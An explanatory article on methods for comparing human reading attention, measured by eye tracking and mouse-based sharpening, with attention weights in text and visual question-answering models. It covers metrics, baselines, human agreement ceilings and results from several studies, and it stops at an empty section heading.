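# Comparing human reading attention with neural attention weights in question answering

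## Eye movements in reading and attention weights in question-answering models

When people read a text, their eyes stop on some words, pass over others and go back to a few. An eye tracker records many times a second where a reader is looking, which shows how long the reader spends on each word. Many neural networks that answer questions about a text compute an attention weight for each word, a number that sets how much the word contributes to the network's next step. Since the second half of the 2010s, researchers in psycholinguistics and natural language processing have compared reading times with attention weights, usually over the same texts and questions, to see whether people and models give weight to the same words.

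Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* that human visual attention inspired the design of neural attention mechanisms, which explains the shared name. But an eye tracker records reading time in milliseconds from outside the reader, whereas an attention weight is a proportion that the model computes while producing an answer. Most direct comparisons date from before 2025 and used recurrent networks or fairly small transformers, so their results describe those models, not the language models of late 2026.

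### What the eyes do

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot for about a fifth of a second, which is called a fixation, and then jump to another. The jump, called a saccade, is so fast that the eyes take in almost nothing on the way. Most saccades go forward, and those that go back to earlier text are called regressions. Readers skip many words without fixating on them. It is well established that they skip short, frequent and predictable words more often, and that difficult words prompt more regressions. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) explains this pattern as a trade-off between understanding the sentence and saving time.

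Researchers can turn eye movements into a number per word in several ways. Suppose a reader fixates "flywheel" for 210 milliseconds, then again for 90 milliseconds, moves on, and later returns to it for 180 milliseconds. The gaze duration, the time on the word before the eye first leaves it, is 300 milliseconds. The reading time, or total fixation duration, is 480 milliseconds. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, count rereading as the number of separate visits minus one, which gives one in this example. They take gaze duration as a sign of early processing and rereading as a sign of later processing.

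For typical values, a good source is the dataset that Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025), in *OneStop*, collected from 360 native speakers of English, who read newspaper articles from the Guardian one paragraph at a time. These are the averages for ordinary reading, where readers did not know the question in advance:

| Measure | What it records | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixation duration | length of a single pause | 192 ms |
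| Gaze duration | time from first entering a word to first leaving it | 215 ms |
| Reading time | sum of all fixations on a word | 307 ms |
| Skipping | words that never get a fixation | 36% |
| First-pass skipping | words the eye passes over on the first reading | 55% |
| Regressions | share of saccades that go backward | 23% |

The gap between the two skipping rates means that readers first look at roughly one word in five only after their eyes have gone past it. The averages for gaze duration and reading time exclude skipped words. Counting those words as zero milliseconds would lower the averages and make the distribution over the text more uneven.

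Much of the variation in reading time comes from simple properties of words. In the same data, each extra letter was associated with about 13 milliseconds more reading time, and each extra bit of surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is given the words before it, with about 7 milliseconds more. A model's scores may therefore correlate with reading times only because they rise with word length, and the better comparisons check for this.

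The purpose of reading matters too. Berzak and colleagues gave half of their participants a question preview, showing them the question before the paragraph. These readers spent an average of 23.1 minutes on the articles, against 28.9 minutes for the others, and still answered more questions correctly (86.9% against 81.2%). A question-answering model normally has the question as part of its input, so readers with a question preview are the closer match, though not every study used them.

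### From gaze samples to words

An eye tracker records a long list of timestamped screen coordinates, which software must convert into fixations on words. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Eye-tracking-while-reading*, a survey of datasets. A program first groups consecutive samples into fixations and saccades. One common algorithm looks for runs of samples that stay inside a small window on the screen, while others use speed, since the eye moves much faster in a saccade than in a fixation. The program then overlays the text, with a rectangle around each word, and assigns each fixation to the rectangle it falls in.

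Choices at each step change the result. For example, setting the minimum fixation length at 50 milliseconds instead of 150 changes which pauses count as fixations, and therefore the reading times of individual words. Vertical errors are especially troublesome because a small drift can move a fixation to the line above or below. In OneStop, Berzak and colleagues used triple line spacing and recalibrated the tracker whenever a reader's gaze failed to register on a target letter before a trial. The average error was about 0.7 letter widths. Two of the researchers then checked 1,296 fixations by hand, and both judged 3.7% of them to be on the wrong line.

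That is close to the best case, since the OneStop tracker took 1,000 samples a second, or about 190 in an average fixation. WebQAmGaze, a question-answering dataset in the survey by Jakobi and colleagues, used participants' webcams, which recorded about 25 samples a second. At that rate, an average fixation yields only four or five samples. Some researchers therefore count the samples that fall on each word instead of detecting fixations.

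Researchers usually calculate each word's share of the total reading time or of the gaze samples. Together, these shares can be called a human attention distribution. A word fixated for 300 milliseconds in a passage with 30 seconds of fixations has a share of 1%.

### Why time should count as attention

Treating a longer look at a word as more attention to it requires an assumption, which most studies take from the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. Their paper *A Theory of Reading* (1980) rests on two claims. The immediacy assumption is that readers try to do all the work on a word, from recognizing it to fitting it into the sentence, while they are looking at it. The eye-mind assumption is that the eye stays on a word "as long as the word is being processed" (quoted in *Feedback beyond accuracy*). If both hold, the time spent looking at a word measures the work it required.

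Just and Carpenter supported this with data from 14 students who read short passages from the science pages of Newsweek and Time. Word properties such as syllable count and frequency accounted for 72% of the variance in the average time per word. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) objected in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* that averaging over readers inflates such effects and that people can take in short words without fixating them.

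The same laboratory also built what now looks like an early version of the comparisons with neural networks. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, describes a program made of if-then rules that interprets a text one word at a time. In each cycle, all the rules that apply take effect together, which may make further rules apply. The program fetches the next word only when no more rules apply to the current one, and the number of cycles it spends on a word corresponds to a reader's gaze duration. The program's purpose was to match reading times, whereas the designers of neural attention had no such aim, so any resemblance between attention weights and reading times has to be discovered afterwards.

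Sood and colleagues cite the 1980 paper for this purpose. They assume a strong relationship between fixations, attention and comprehension, reasoning that people look longer or more often at whatever is harder to process. But words that are harder to process aren't necessarily more useful for answering the question. For example, readers may look longer at a rare surname even if it is irrelevant to the question.

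### How a model computes attention weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, "tokenization" may become "token" and "ization". The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and uses attention to update one token's vector with information from the vectors of others.

To do this the network multiplies the vectors by matrices that it has learned in training, which gives three new kinds of vector. A query comes from the token that the network is about to update. Each token that it may draw on supplies a key, which the network matches against the query, and a value, which is the content that the token passes on. For a query q and the key k_i of token i, the attention weight is

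a_i = softmax(q·k_i/√d) = exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d)

where d is the number of entries in the query and in each key, and j runs over all the tokens available. The dot product q·k_i multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in a similar direction. Sums over more entries tend to spread more widely, and dividing by √d compensates for that. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up, and the sum goes into the new representation of the token that supplied the query.

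Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it, whereas a reader can spend longer on the whole passage. Softmax also gives every token a weight above zero, but readers never fixate about a third of the words.

Tokenization also complicates the comparison. To get one number per word, researchers usually add up the weights of the word's tokens. Long words tend to have more tokens, so, as Zou and colleagues note, they would get more weight even if a model spread its attention evenly across tokens. Long words also take people longer to read.

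### One set of weights or many

In older question-answering systems, it was fairly clear which weights to compare. The Stanford Attentive Reader, one of the models in the study by Zou and colleagues, is a recurrent network, which means that it goes through a text word by word and keeps a running summary, in this case once in each direction. It condenses the question into a single vector and scores every passage word by its similarity to that vector, using a learned similarity function instead of the scaled dot product. It then uses the resulting weights to add up the word vectors into one representation of the passage. Each question therefore gives one attention weight per passage word, and researchers can compare these weights directly with reading times.

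A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes many sets of attention weights instead of a single list. Each token has its own query and draws on all the tokens available to it, including itself. Within a layer, several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices and so its own weights. The next layer repeats the process on the updated vectors. The transformers that Zou and colleagues tested, BERT and two of its relatives, have 12 layers with 12 heads each. For an input of 400 tokens, one head computes 160,000 weights and the whole model about 23 million.

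Measuring "the model's attention" to a word requires choosing among many weights. Zou and colleagues kept only the weights whose query comes from a special token at the start of the input, because the model uses that token's final vector to score an answer. This still leaves 144 weights for every token in the passage. Other researchers average over heads, use only the last layer or combine the layers mathematically, and the choice can affect how well the model appears to agree with people.

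BERT is an encoder, which processes the whole input at once and lets each token draw on tokens both before and after it. A decoder-only model generates text one token at a time, and each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If the passage comes before the question, such a model computes its representations of the passage without any influence from the question, whereas an encoder can use the question in either order. The decoder-only model is then in a similar position to a reader without a question preview, who goes through the text not knowing what to look for. It also produces a new set of weights for every token of the answer, which makes it unclear which token's weights to compare with the eye movements of someone who read the passage once.

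### Forms of question

The form of the question affects what readers and models have to do. In multiple choice, the most common form in this literature, they select from a few given answers. RACE, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese schools, offers four options, and MovieQA, a collection of questions about film plot summaries, offers five. The transformers that Zou and colleagues tested process the passage and question with each option separately, then select the option with the highest score. The model therefore produces a different set of attention weights for each option, and Zou and colleagues used the set for the correct one.

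In answer-span tasks, the answer is a stretch of the passage, and the model marks where it starts and ends, so a few words are clearly the right place to look. In multiple-choice tasks, the relevant words are often harder to pick out. In OneStop, for example, the part of the paragraph that a reader needs averages about 32 words and rarely contains the answer in the same wording. Free-answer tasks require the reader or model to compose a response, which may draw on the whole text. Sood and colleagues included a free-answer condition in their experiment, but compared attention only on ordinary multiple choice with the text in view. In questions about images, the model's weights usually fall on regions of a picture, and researchers compare them with where people look, although people also have to read the question.

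### What researchers want to know

The most basic question is whether the words with the highest attention weights also get the longest reading times. The answer depends on how agreement is measured and what the result is compared with. People read differently from one another, so even a perfect model of the average reader would not match every individual.

A second question is whether agreement between model and human attention goes with correct answers. Sood and colleagues asked the stronger question of whether attention models do well at reading comprehension because they emulate human attention. One can test a weaker version by checking whether more accurate models have more human-like attention, or whether a single model's attention is more human-like on the questions it answers correctly. These two tests may give different results.

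Agreement between attention weights and reading times could help explain the model, the reader, or neither. Researchers hope that attention weights reveal which words a model's answer depended on, but they dispute whether the weights are a reliable guide to this, even without any comparison to human readers. Zou and colleagues start from the idea that people distribute their attention so as to do well at the task. A network that has learned to answer the same questions without eye-tracking data offers a way to test this. If its weights predict reading times, the demands of the task may partly explain where people look.

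## How gaze and attention weights are turned into comparable numbers

To compare readers with a model, researchers give each word in a text one number from the readers and one from the model. To get the readers' numbers, they assign gaze to words, put fast and slow readers on the same scale and average over people. To get the model's numbers, they choose which attention weights to use, merge tokens into words, drop the tokens that no reader saw and rescale the rest. Then they calculate how well the two sets of numbers agree. Studies differ at almost every step, and some choices raise the agreement without any change to the model.

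### Combining the readers

Once software has assigned every fixation to a word, researchers have to decide how to count skipped words. Suppose ten people read "The bridge opened in 1932", and only one of them fixates "in", for 200 milliseconds. Counting the other nine as zero gives an average of 20 milliseconds. Leaving them out, as *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) does, gives 200, about as much as for a word that everyone fixated once. Leaving out skips makes sense in a study of how long people need to process a word, but in a human attention distribution it would hide that nine of the ten readers never looked at the word.

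Readers also differ in speed. Suppose a slow reader spends 4 seconds on the sentence, half of it on "1932", and a fast reader spends 1 second, a fifth of it on "1932". Adding up their times gives "1932" 2.2 seconds out of 5, or 44%, while averaging their shares gives 35%. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) divided each reader's time on a word by that reader's total for the text, then averaged these shares, so every reader counted equally. Zou and colleagues averaged the reading times, which gives slow readers more influence, and included only people who had answered the question correctly. Zou's team then converted the averages to z-scores within each passage by subtracting the passage's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

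Averaging removes much of the noise in individual data, so a model usually correlates better with the average reader than it does, on average, with each reader separately. Averaging over models has the same effect. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which compares 17 models with people looking at sequences of icons, warns against confusing the mean of the models' correlations with the correlation of their averaged attention.

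### Choosing among the model's weights

For each input, an attention head produces a square table of weights. A token's row holds the weights it assigns as a query, and its column holds the weights it receives as a key. Since each row sums to one, averaging along the rows would give every token the same score. Researchers can instead use a single row, as Zou and colleagues did with the special token from which BERT computes its answer, or average down the columns to get the average weight each token receives.

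Sood and colleagues took the last layer's attention table from XLNet, the transformer in their study, kept the largest value in each token's vector of weights, and divided these values by their sum. A single strong link can therefore give a token a high score. Their recurrent and convolutional models had two stages of attention, one over words and one over sentences. The sentence stage put nearly all its weight on one sentence, so they used only the word stage. Their comparison thus leaves out much of how those models narrowed down the text.

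The choice of layer is just as unsettled. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) averaged over the heads of the last layer and also used attention flow, which combines the weights of successive layers. Brandl and colleagues (2024) tried the first layer, the last layer and attention rollout, another way of combining layers.

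If a model has 144 heads, some of them will agree with a particular set of readers by luck, so reporting the best head's score can overstate the agreement. Choosing the head on one part of the data and scoring it on another guards against this. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation over 200 images to choose among 32 heads. The same head came out best in all five folds, for both of the transformers and both tasks, so the choice was at least stable.

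Another option is to compare pairs of words, which removes the need to choose a query. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted how often readers' eyes went back from each word to each earlier word in the sentence, and compared these counts with the attention weights for the same pairs. Their 148 sentences yielded 7,421 pairs. This method suits decoder-only models, whose attention also runs only backward, but it doesn't measure how long people looked at a word the first time.

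### Merging tokens into words

Suppose a tokenizer splits "1932" into three tokens and leaves the other four words of the sentence whole. An attention head that weights all seven tokens equally gives each 1/7, or about 0.14. If researchers sum the weights within each word, "1932" gets 0.43, three times as much as any other word. If they average them, all five words get 0.14, or 0.20 after rescaling to sum to 1. The same head therefore appears to focus on the date under summing but to treat all words equally under averaging.

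Zou and colleagues summed the attention weights of each word's tokens. A good argument for this is that the sum is the total weight the network gives to the word. But summing tends to give long words more weight, and people also look longer at long words, so it can produce agreement that has nothing to do with the question or even with the meaning of the text. Brandl and colleagues (2022) took the maximum instead, which gives the same result as averaging when attention is spread evenly across a word's tokens.

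When a word can also be the query, as in the pairs of Wu and colleagues, merging its tokens takes two operations. They summed the weights to a word's tokens and averaged the weights from them. Averaging keeps each row of the merged table summing to one. Each token's weights already sum to one, so adding the rows of a three-token word would give a total of three.

### Dropping special tokens and rescaling

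A model's input usually contains tokens that aren't part of the passage, such as start markers, separators, the question and the answer options. Researchers remove these before comparing the weights with reading times. Some also remove tokens at the edges of the input, because transformers tend to give these a lot of weight whatever the words are. For example, Brandl and colleagues (2022) leave out the first and last token of every sentence.

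The effect can be very large in decoder-only models, where the first token often collects attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Researchers call this an attention sink. Wu and colleagues report that as much as 79% of the attention from later words went to the first word of the sentence in the DeepSeek models. Comparing such weights would mostly measure attention to that one word, so they removed it before measuring how much the models' attention distributions differed from one another.

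After these removals, the remaining weights no longer sum to one, so researchers divide each by their total. The result is a proper distribution, but it no longer shows how much attention the whole passage received. A head that gives the passage 5% of its weight can look identical to one that gives it 95%. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* acknowledges that its analysis can't show how much attention a model paid to the icons compared with the rest of the prompt.

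### Five words, two models

There are several ways to score agreement, and they can disagree about which model is closer to people. Here are made-up distributions for the example sentence, after all the steps above:

| | The | bridge | opened | in | 1932 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Model A | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

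Model A ranks the words in the same order as the readers but gives the date too much weight. Model B's weights are all within 0.03 of the readers' values but, unlike the readers, it ranks "opened" above "bridge".

**Spearman correlation** compares only the order. It replaces each number with its rank and, if there are no ties, equals

1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. For model A every difference is zero, so the correlation is 1.0. For model B two words are off by one rank each, which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Spearman correlation ignores the size of the numbers: model A could put 96% of its weight on "1932" and still score 1.0, provided the order of the other words stayed the same. It also treats a swap between two words that hardly anyone read as seriously as a swap at the top.

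**Pearson correlation** uses the sizes. It measures how closely a plot of the model's numbers against the readers' fits a straight line. Model A gets 0.98 and model B 0.99. It ignores the steepness and height of that line. A nearly flat distribution of 0.196, 0.200, 0.199, 0.194 and 0.211 would have a perfect Pearson correlation with these readers, even though the date and the word "in" get almost the same weight. A few words with very high values can also dominate the result.

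**Kullback-Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. With h_i for the readers' share of word i and m_i for the model's,

KL(human‖model) = Σ h_i ln(h_i/m_i)

KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For model A, the first four words contribute 0.035, 0.058, 0.089 and 0.038, because the model gives each of them less weight than the readers do. "1932" contributes −0.150, and the total is about 0.069 nats. The total for model B is about 0.004. KL divergence ranks B well ahead of A, while Spearman correlation ranks A first. The Spearman ranking is more useful for learning which words matter most, and the KL ranking for learning how much time each word gets.

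KL divergence is asymmetric, and the direction matters a lot when there are zeros. If the human distribution comes first, as in the study of movie plots by Sood and colleagues, a word that nobody looked at contributes nothing, so how the model divides its weight among such words doesn't matter. But the divergence can grow without limit if the model assigns almost no weight to a word that people did read. If the model's distribution comes first, a single word that no reader fixated makes the divergence infinite.

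Zeros in an attention map can affect KL divergence much more than Pearson correlation. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) showed this in research on saliency models, which predict where people look in pictures. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, they took maps of real human fixations and set a random quarter of the most-viewed pixels to zero. The damaged maps still had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the originals, but their KL divergence was 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map. Researchers often add a small constant to avoid zeros, but then the score depends partly on the constant.

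**Jensen-Shannon divergence** largely solves this problem. It averages the two distributions word by word, then takes the mean of their KL divergences from that average. It's symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Model A gets 0.017 and model B 0.001. Because of the symmetry, it can't show whether the model missed words that people read or favored words that they skipped.

It is also not obvious what counts as a large divergence. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) proposes comparing the divergence between models with a reference value, which is the divergence between two models that have the same structure, size and training data but slightly different training strategies. The equivalent for readers would be the divergence between two groups of people.

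**ROC-AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs a yes-or-no label for each word, such as whether annotators marked it as part of the rationale. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If the annotators mark "opened" and "1932", there are six pairs of one marked and one unmarked word. Model A scores the marked word higher in five of them, for a ROC-AUC of 0.83, and model B does so in all six, for 1.0. The readers also get 0.83, because they looked longer at "bridge" than at "opened". If the annotators mark only "1932", both models and the readers get 1.0.

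Like Spearman correlation, ROC-AUC ignores the strength of a preference, as *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) points out. The same paper stresses that the result depends on the choice of negative cases. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, and Bylinskii and colleagues found that a blob in the center scored 0.78 when the negatives came from the whole image, but 0.51 when they came from places where people had looked in other images. For texts, a similar choice is whether to include words like "the" among the negatives, since almost any score that rises with word length will rank them low.

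The measures often agree. Brandl and colleagues (2022) found hardly any difference between Spearman and Pearson correlations, and Bylinskii and colleagues found that Pearson correlation and AUC ranked saliency models similarly, while KL divergence was an outlier. None of the measures in the example accounts for reading order or the distance between words. If the tracker's error moves a fixation from "opened" to "in", it counts the same as a move to the other end of the passage.

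Pooling words from sentences of different lengths also inflates the correlation between gaze and attention. The average share per word is 0.20 in a 5-word sentence and 0.05 in a 20-word sentence, for both readers and models, so the pooled shares will correlate even if the model's weights within each sentence are random. In 2022, Brandl and colleagues calculated their correlations at two levels to separate this effect from the importance of individual words.

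### Regression on many heads

Instead of picking a head or averaging over all of them, researchers can let a regression combine them. It predicts the reading time of word i as

b_0 + Σ_h b_h a_ih

where a_ih is the attention weight of word i in head h, and the coefficients b are those that best fit the human data. Zou and colleagues did this with 144 heads. With so many coefficients, a regression can fit a lot of noise, so they used five-fold cross-validation: they fitted the coefficients on four fifths of the data, predicted the remaining fifth and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual reading times.

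Wu and colleagues were stricter about the choice of layer. Their sentences came from five articles. They tested each regression on an article that was not used to fit it, and chose the layer using only the other four. They used ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small and helps when many heads carry similar information.

A regression ignores how the network combines its heads. Some coefficients may be negative, meaning people spend less time on the words to which those heads give more weight. A high score therefore shows that the heads together can predict reading times, but not that the model distributes its attention as people do. The average over the heads may fit much worse.

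### How well people predict one another

Gaze data differ between readers of the same text, partly because people read differently and partly because of measurement error. Both limit how closely a model can match the data. The human agreement ceiling estimates this limit from how well one group of readers' data predicts another's.

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling for predicting which words people look at with split-half reliability. *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* averaged each eye-movement measure for each word over the odd-numbered participants, did the same for the even-numbered ones and correlated the two sets of averages across words. It also reports another kind of reliability, which compares each participant's odd and even words. That kind can be high simply because slow readers are slow throughout, so it can't serve as the ceiling.

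A single split may produce an unusually high or low correlation by chance. *Optimizing Fixation Filters for Eye-Tracking on Small Screens*, a study of advertisements, randomly divided 156 participants into halves 1,000 times and averaged the resulting correlations.

Averages over half of the readers are noisier than averages over the full group. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at r, the estimated reliability of the full group's averages is 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.75 for r = 0.6. Even a model that predicted the true averages exactly would correlate with the measured ones at only about √0.75, or 0.87, because the human data still contain noise. A model with a correlation of 0.5 therefore reaches 83% of the ceiling if the ceiling is the raw split-half correlation of 0.6, but 58% if it is 0.87. A model can also exceed 0.6 without being better than a perfect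 model of the average reader, because its predictions needn't contain the noise found in each half of the readers.

Bylinskii and colleagues estimated a ceiling that doesn't depend on the number of observers. They had 39 people look at each image, measured how well n of them predicted another n for every n from 1 to 19, and extrapolated to an infinite number of observers. This gave a ceiling of 0.92 for AUC, instead of 1. They also scored one person's fixations as a prediction of everyone else's. The Pearson correlation was 0.53, well above chance, but the KL divergence, where lower is better, was 6.19, about three times that of a uniform map. This is because one person looks at only a few places in two seconds, which leaves many zeros in the predicted map.

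Ceilings also depend on the material and the method. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), the attention maps of different people for the same image and question had a mean rank correlation of 0.623. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that language models predict eye-tracking data better than they predict self-paced reading times. In self-paced reading, people press a key for each new word, and the paper suggests that noise in the key presses may be part of the reason. The same raw correlation may therefore be impressive on one dataset and mediocre on another.

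### What a simpler explanation would score

A comparison also needs a baseline, and zero is often too low. In *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022), a study of sentiment classification, a trained model's attention weights had a Spearman correlation of about 0.2 with random values on both datasets. The correlation with truly random values should be near zero, so the procedure itself probably created some agreement, perhaps through the effect of sentence length described above. The researchers instead took the result as evidence that the weights weren't random.

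Shuffling gives a more direct estimate of chance. Zou and colleagues shuffled the reading times among the words of each passage 500 times and recalculated the score each time. If the real score is higher than all 500, the p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. This test is fairly easy to pass because shuffling also breaks the link between reading time and word length, so even a score based only on word length would pass.

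Word length and frequency therefore need their own baselines. One can calculate how well they alone predict reading times, or remove their contribution from the reading times and then test whether attention predicts what is left. Zou and colleagues did both, and included surprisal as well. Brandl and colleagues (2022) used word frequency and E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that psychologists built long before transformers. If attention weights can't predict reading times better than word frequency does, there's little reason to think that they reflect how people read for a purpose.

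Position is another simple explanation. Readers may slow down near the start of a passage or line, and attention heads often favor particular positions too. Zou and colleagues used a word's horizontal position on the screen, its line number and its paragraph number as predictors. For images, one can use another picture's fixation map as the prediction, which keeps habits such as looking at the center but has no information about the picture being tested. Bylinskii and colleagues found that such maps reached an AUC of 0.68. In the icon experiment of *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, subtracting each position's average from both the gaze and attention data changed the direction of a result. One family of heads correlated positively with human gaze (0.37) only after this correction, while another correlated negatively (−0.29).

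Finally, researchers can run the same procedure on an untrained model, which has the same architecture and tokenizer but random parameters. This model has learned nothing about language or the task, so any agreement with readers must come from something else, such as the splitting of long words into several tokens. This effect can be strong. When token weights are summed, the head with perfectly even attention gives the five words weights of 0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.43. Its Pearson correlation with the readers is 0.93, and its KL divergence is 0.033 nats, less than half that of model A, which had all five words in the right order.

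## Questions about images: where people look and how they read the question

Simple baselines matter just as much when the question is about a picture. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, a 2016 paper by Abhishek Das and colleagues, compared human attention maps with the attention weights of two neural networks that answer questions about photographs. It found that the networks' weights matched the human maps better than chance, but that a baseline matched them much better. The baseline was a blob in the center of the picture, the same for every photograph and question.

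### Sharpening a blurred photograph

Das's team tracked attention with mouse movements instead of an eye tracker. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a blurred photograph with a question about it, and rubbed the mouse over the parts they wanted to see more clearly. Each stroke sharpened the spot further, and the sharpened areas became the attention map.

The team tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too early. For example, a worker counting the players in a picture might sharpen two of them and never discover the third. In the second, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still allowing someone else to answer. The third version added the original photograph. Other people then answered from the partly sharpened images and got 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2%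 right for the three versions, against 80.0% with the full photograph. The team chose the second version. About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

One of the two networks, the Stacked Attention Network, computes weights over the image in two successive steps. The other, the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, computes separate image weights from the question's words, its phrases and the question as a whole. The team reduced all maps to a grid of 14 by 14 cells and calculated Spearman correlations with the human maps:

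| Map | All validation questions | Human maps without a center bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Blob in the center | 0.458 | – |
| Another person | 0.623 | – |

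The saliency model knows nothing about the question, but it still did almost twice as well as the best network.

For the last column, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the central blob. The networks then scored higher than the saliency model, which they called promising. This is weak evidence, because selecting maps this way penalizes any prediction that favors the center. The saliency maps had a correlation of 0.877 with the blob, so their score was almost certain to fall. The networks' own correlations were only 0.04 to 0.11.

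### Why sharpening is only a stand-in for gaze

Sharpening part of a picture is more deliberate than looking at it. The workers already knew the answer and were selecting evidence for somebody else, so their maps are closer to rationales than to records of a search. The maps don't show false starts or the order in which workers examined parts of the picture. Sharpening the background takes several mouse strokes, whereas glancing at it takes a fraction of a second, so workers paid by the task have a reason to skip it.

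*VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) later used eye tracking to record gaze for some of the same questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.612 between the gaze maps and the sharpening maps. The gaze maps had a correlation of 0.710 with those from another laboratory's eye tracker, and of 0.769 between the study's own participants. Sharpening maps therefore capture much of the same information as gaze maps, but a model could match one better than the other.

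### Recording gaze on the question too

VQA-MHUG was the first dataset to include gaze on the written question as well as on the image. Its 49 participants read each question, moved on to the image when they were ready, and then answered or skipped the question, with no time limit. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second. The dataset covers 3,990 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection, with three participants for each question. The researchers chose questions that were easy for people but hard for two existing models, and balanced them across 12 kinds of reasoning, such as counting or reading text in the image.

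The researchers also checked whether the gaze maps included enough of the picture to answer the question. Two new participants saw 300 images showing only the parts that others had looked at. The two participants got 62.43% right, against 63.87% for people who had seen the whole image.

The five models were among the best entries in the yearly VQA challenges from 2017 to 2020. Four of them distribute their attention over boxes that an object detector has drawn around things in the picture. The fifth, a version of the Modular Co-Attention Network (MCAN), uses the cells of a regular grid. The researchers trained each model 12 times from different random starting points, kept the nine most accurate runs and averaged the results:

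| Model | Accuracy | Correlation with gaze on the image | Correlation with gaze on the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCAN, grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, boxes | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| Bilinear Attention Network (BAN) | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| Multimodal Factorized Bilinear network (MFB) | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

These are Spearman correlations, and Jensen-Shannon divergence gave a similar picture.

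Among the four models with boxes, the more accurate ones also had more human-like attention to the image. The grid model, however, was the most accurate of the five and the least human-like. Its correlation with human attention was 0.509, not far above the 0.473 for a central blob. The real margin may be smaller, because the researchers compared the blob with individual participants but compared the models with the average of three participants, which is easier to predict than an individual.

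It's also unclear how much to trust differences of this size. *Analysing Human vs. Neural Attention in VQA* (Ma, 2024), a master's thesis from the same university, retrained both versions of MCAN and compared them with the same gaze data. The correlations were 0.684 with boxes and 0.648 with the grid, and the divergences were much lower than in the original study, for reasons Ma could not fully explain. The boxes still did better, but their lead in correlation fell from 0.093 to 0.036. Retraining the grid model raised its correlation by 0.139, more than the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

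### Does it help to read the question like a person?

Three of the five models had slightly negative correlations for the question, so they tended to give more weight to words that people spent less time on. Pythia and MFB, the two with positive correlations, weight the question's words before combining them with the image. Participants similarly read the question before seeing the picture. BAN instead computes one set of weights for words and image parts together.

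MCAN's result is harder to interpret. The model is a transformer, and the researchers used the weights from its final step, which condenses the question into one vector. By then each word's vector also contains information from the other words, so a high weight at the position of "color" needn't mean that the word itself was important.

The two most accurate models had near-zero correlations with human gaze on the question, so comparing whole models would suggest that human-like reading of the question doesn't help. Sood and colleagues also looked at individual questions within each model. They used ordinal logistic regression, a method for ordered outcomes, to predict how well the model's answer matched those of ten human annotators. The predictors were the correlation with gaze on the question, the correlation with gaze on the image, and the interaction between the two.

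For all five models, a lower correlation on the question text went with a lower chance of a correct answer, with t-values from −2.20 for BAN to −5.50 for MCAN with boxes. The image correlation was a significant predictor for only three models, and Pythia's t-value of −1.83 would miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. But the t-value largest in magnitude, −8.32, was for the image correlation in the grid version of MCAN.

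The regression alone can't establish the researchers' conclusion that making models read questions more like people would improve their accuracy. A short, simple question may be easier for a model both to answer and to weight as a person would, and the regression doesn't control for question length or the kind of reasoning required. It also doesn't account for the effect of word length on reading time. A t-value is also a poor measure of effect size, since with about 3,900 questions even a small effect can be significant.

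### Separating right answers from wrong ones

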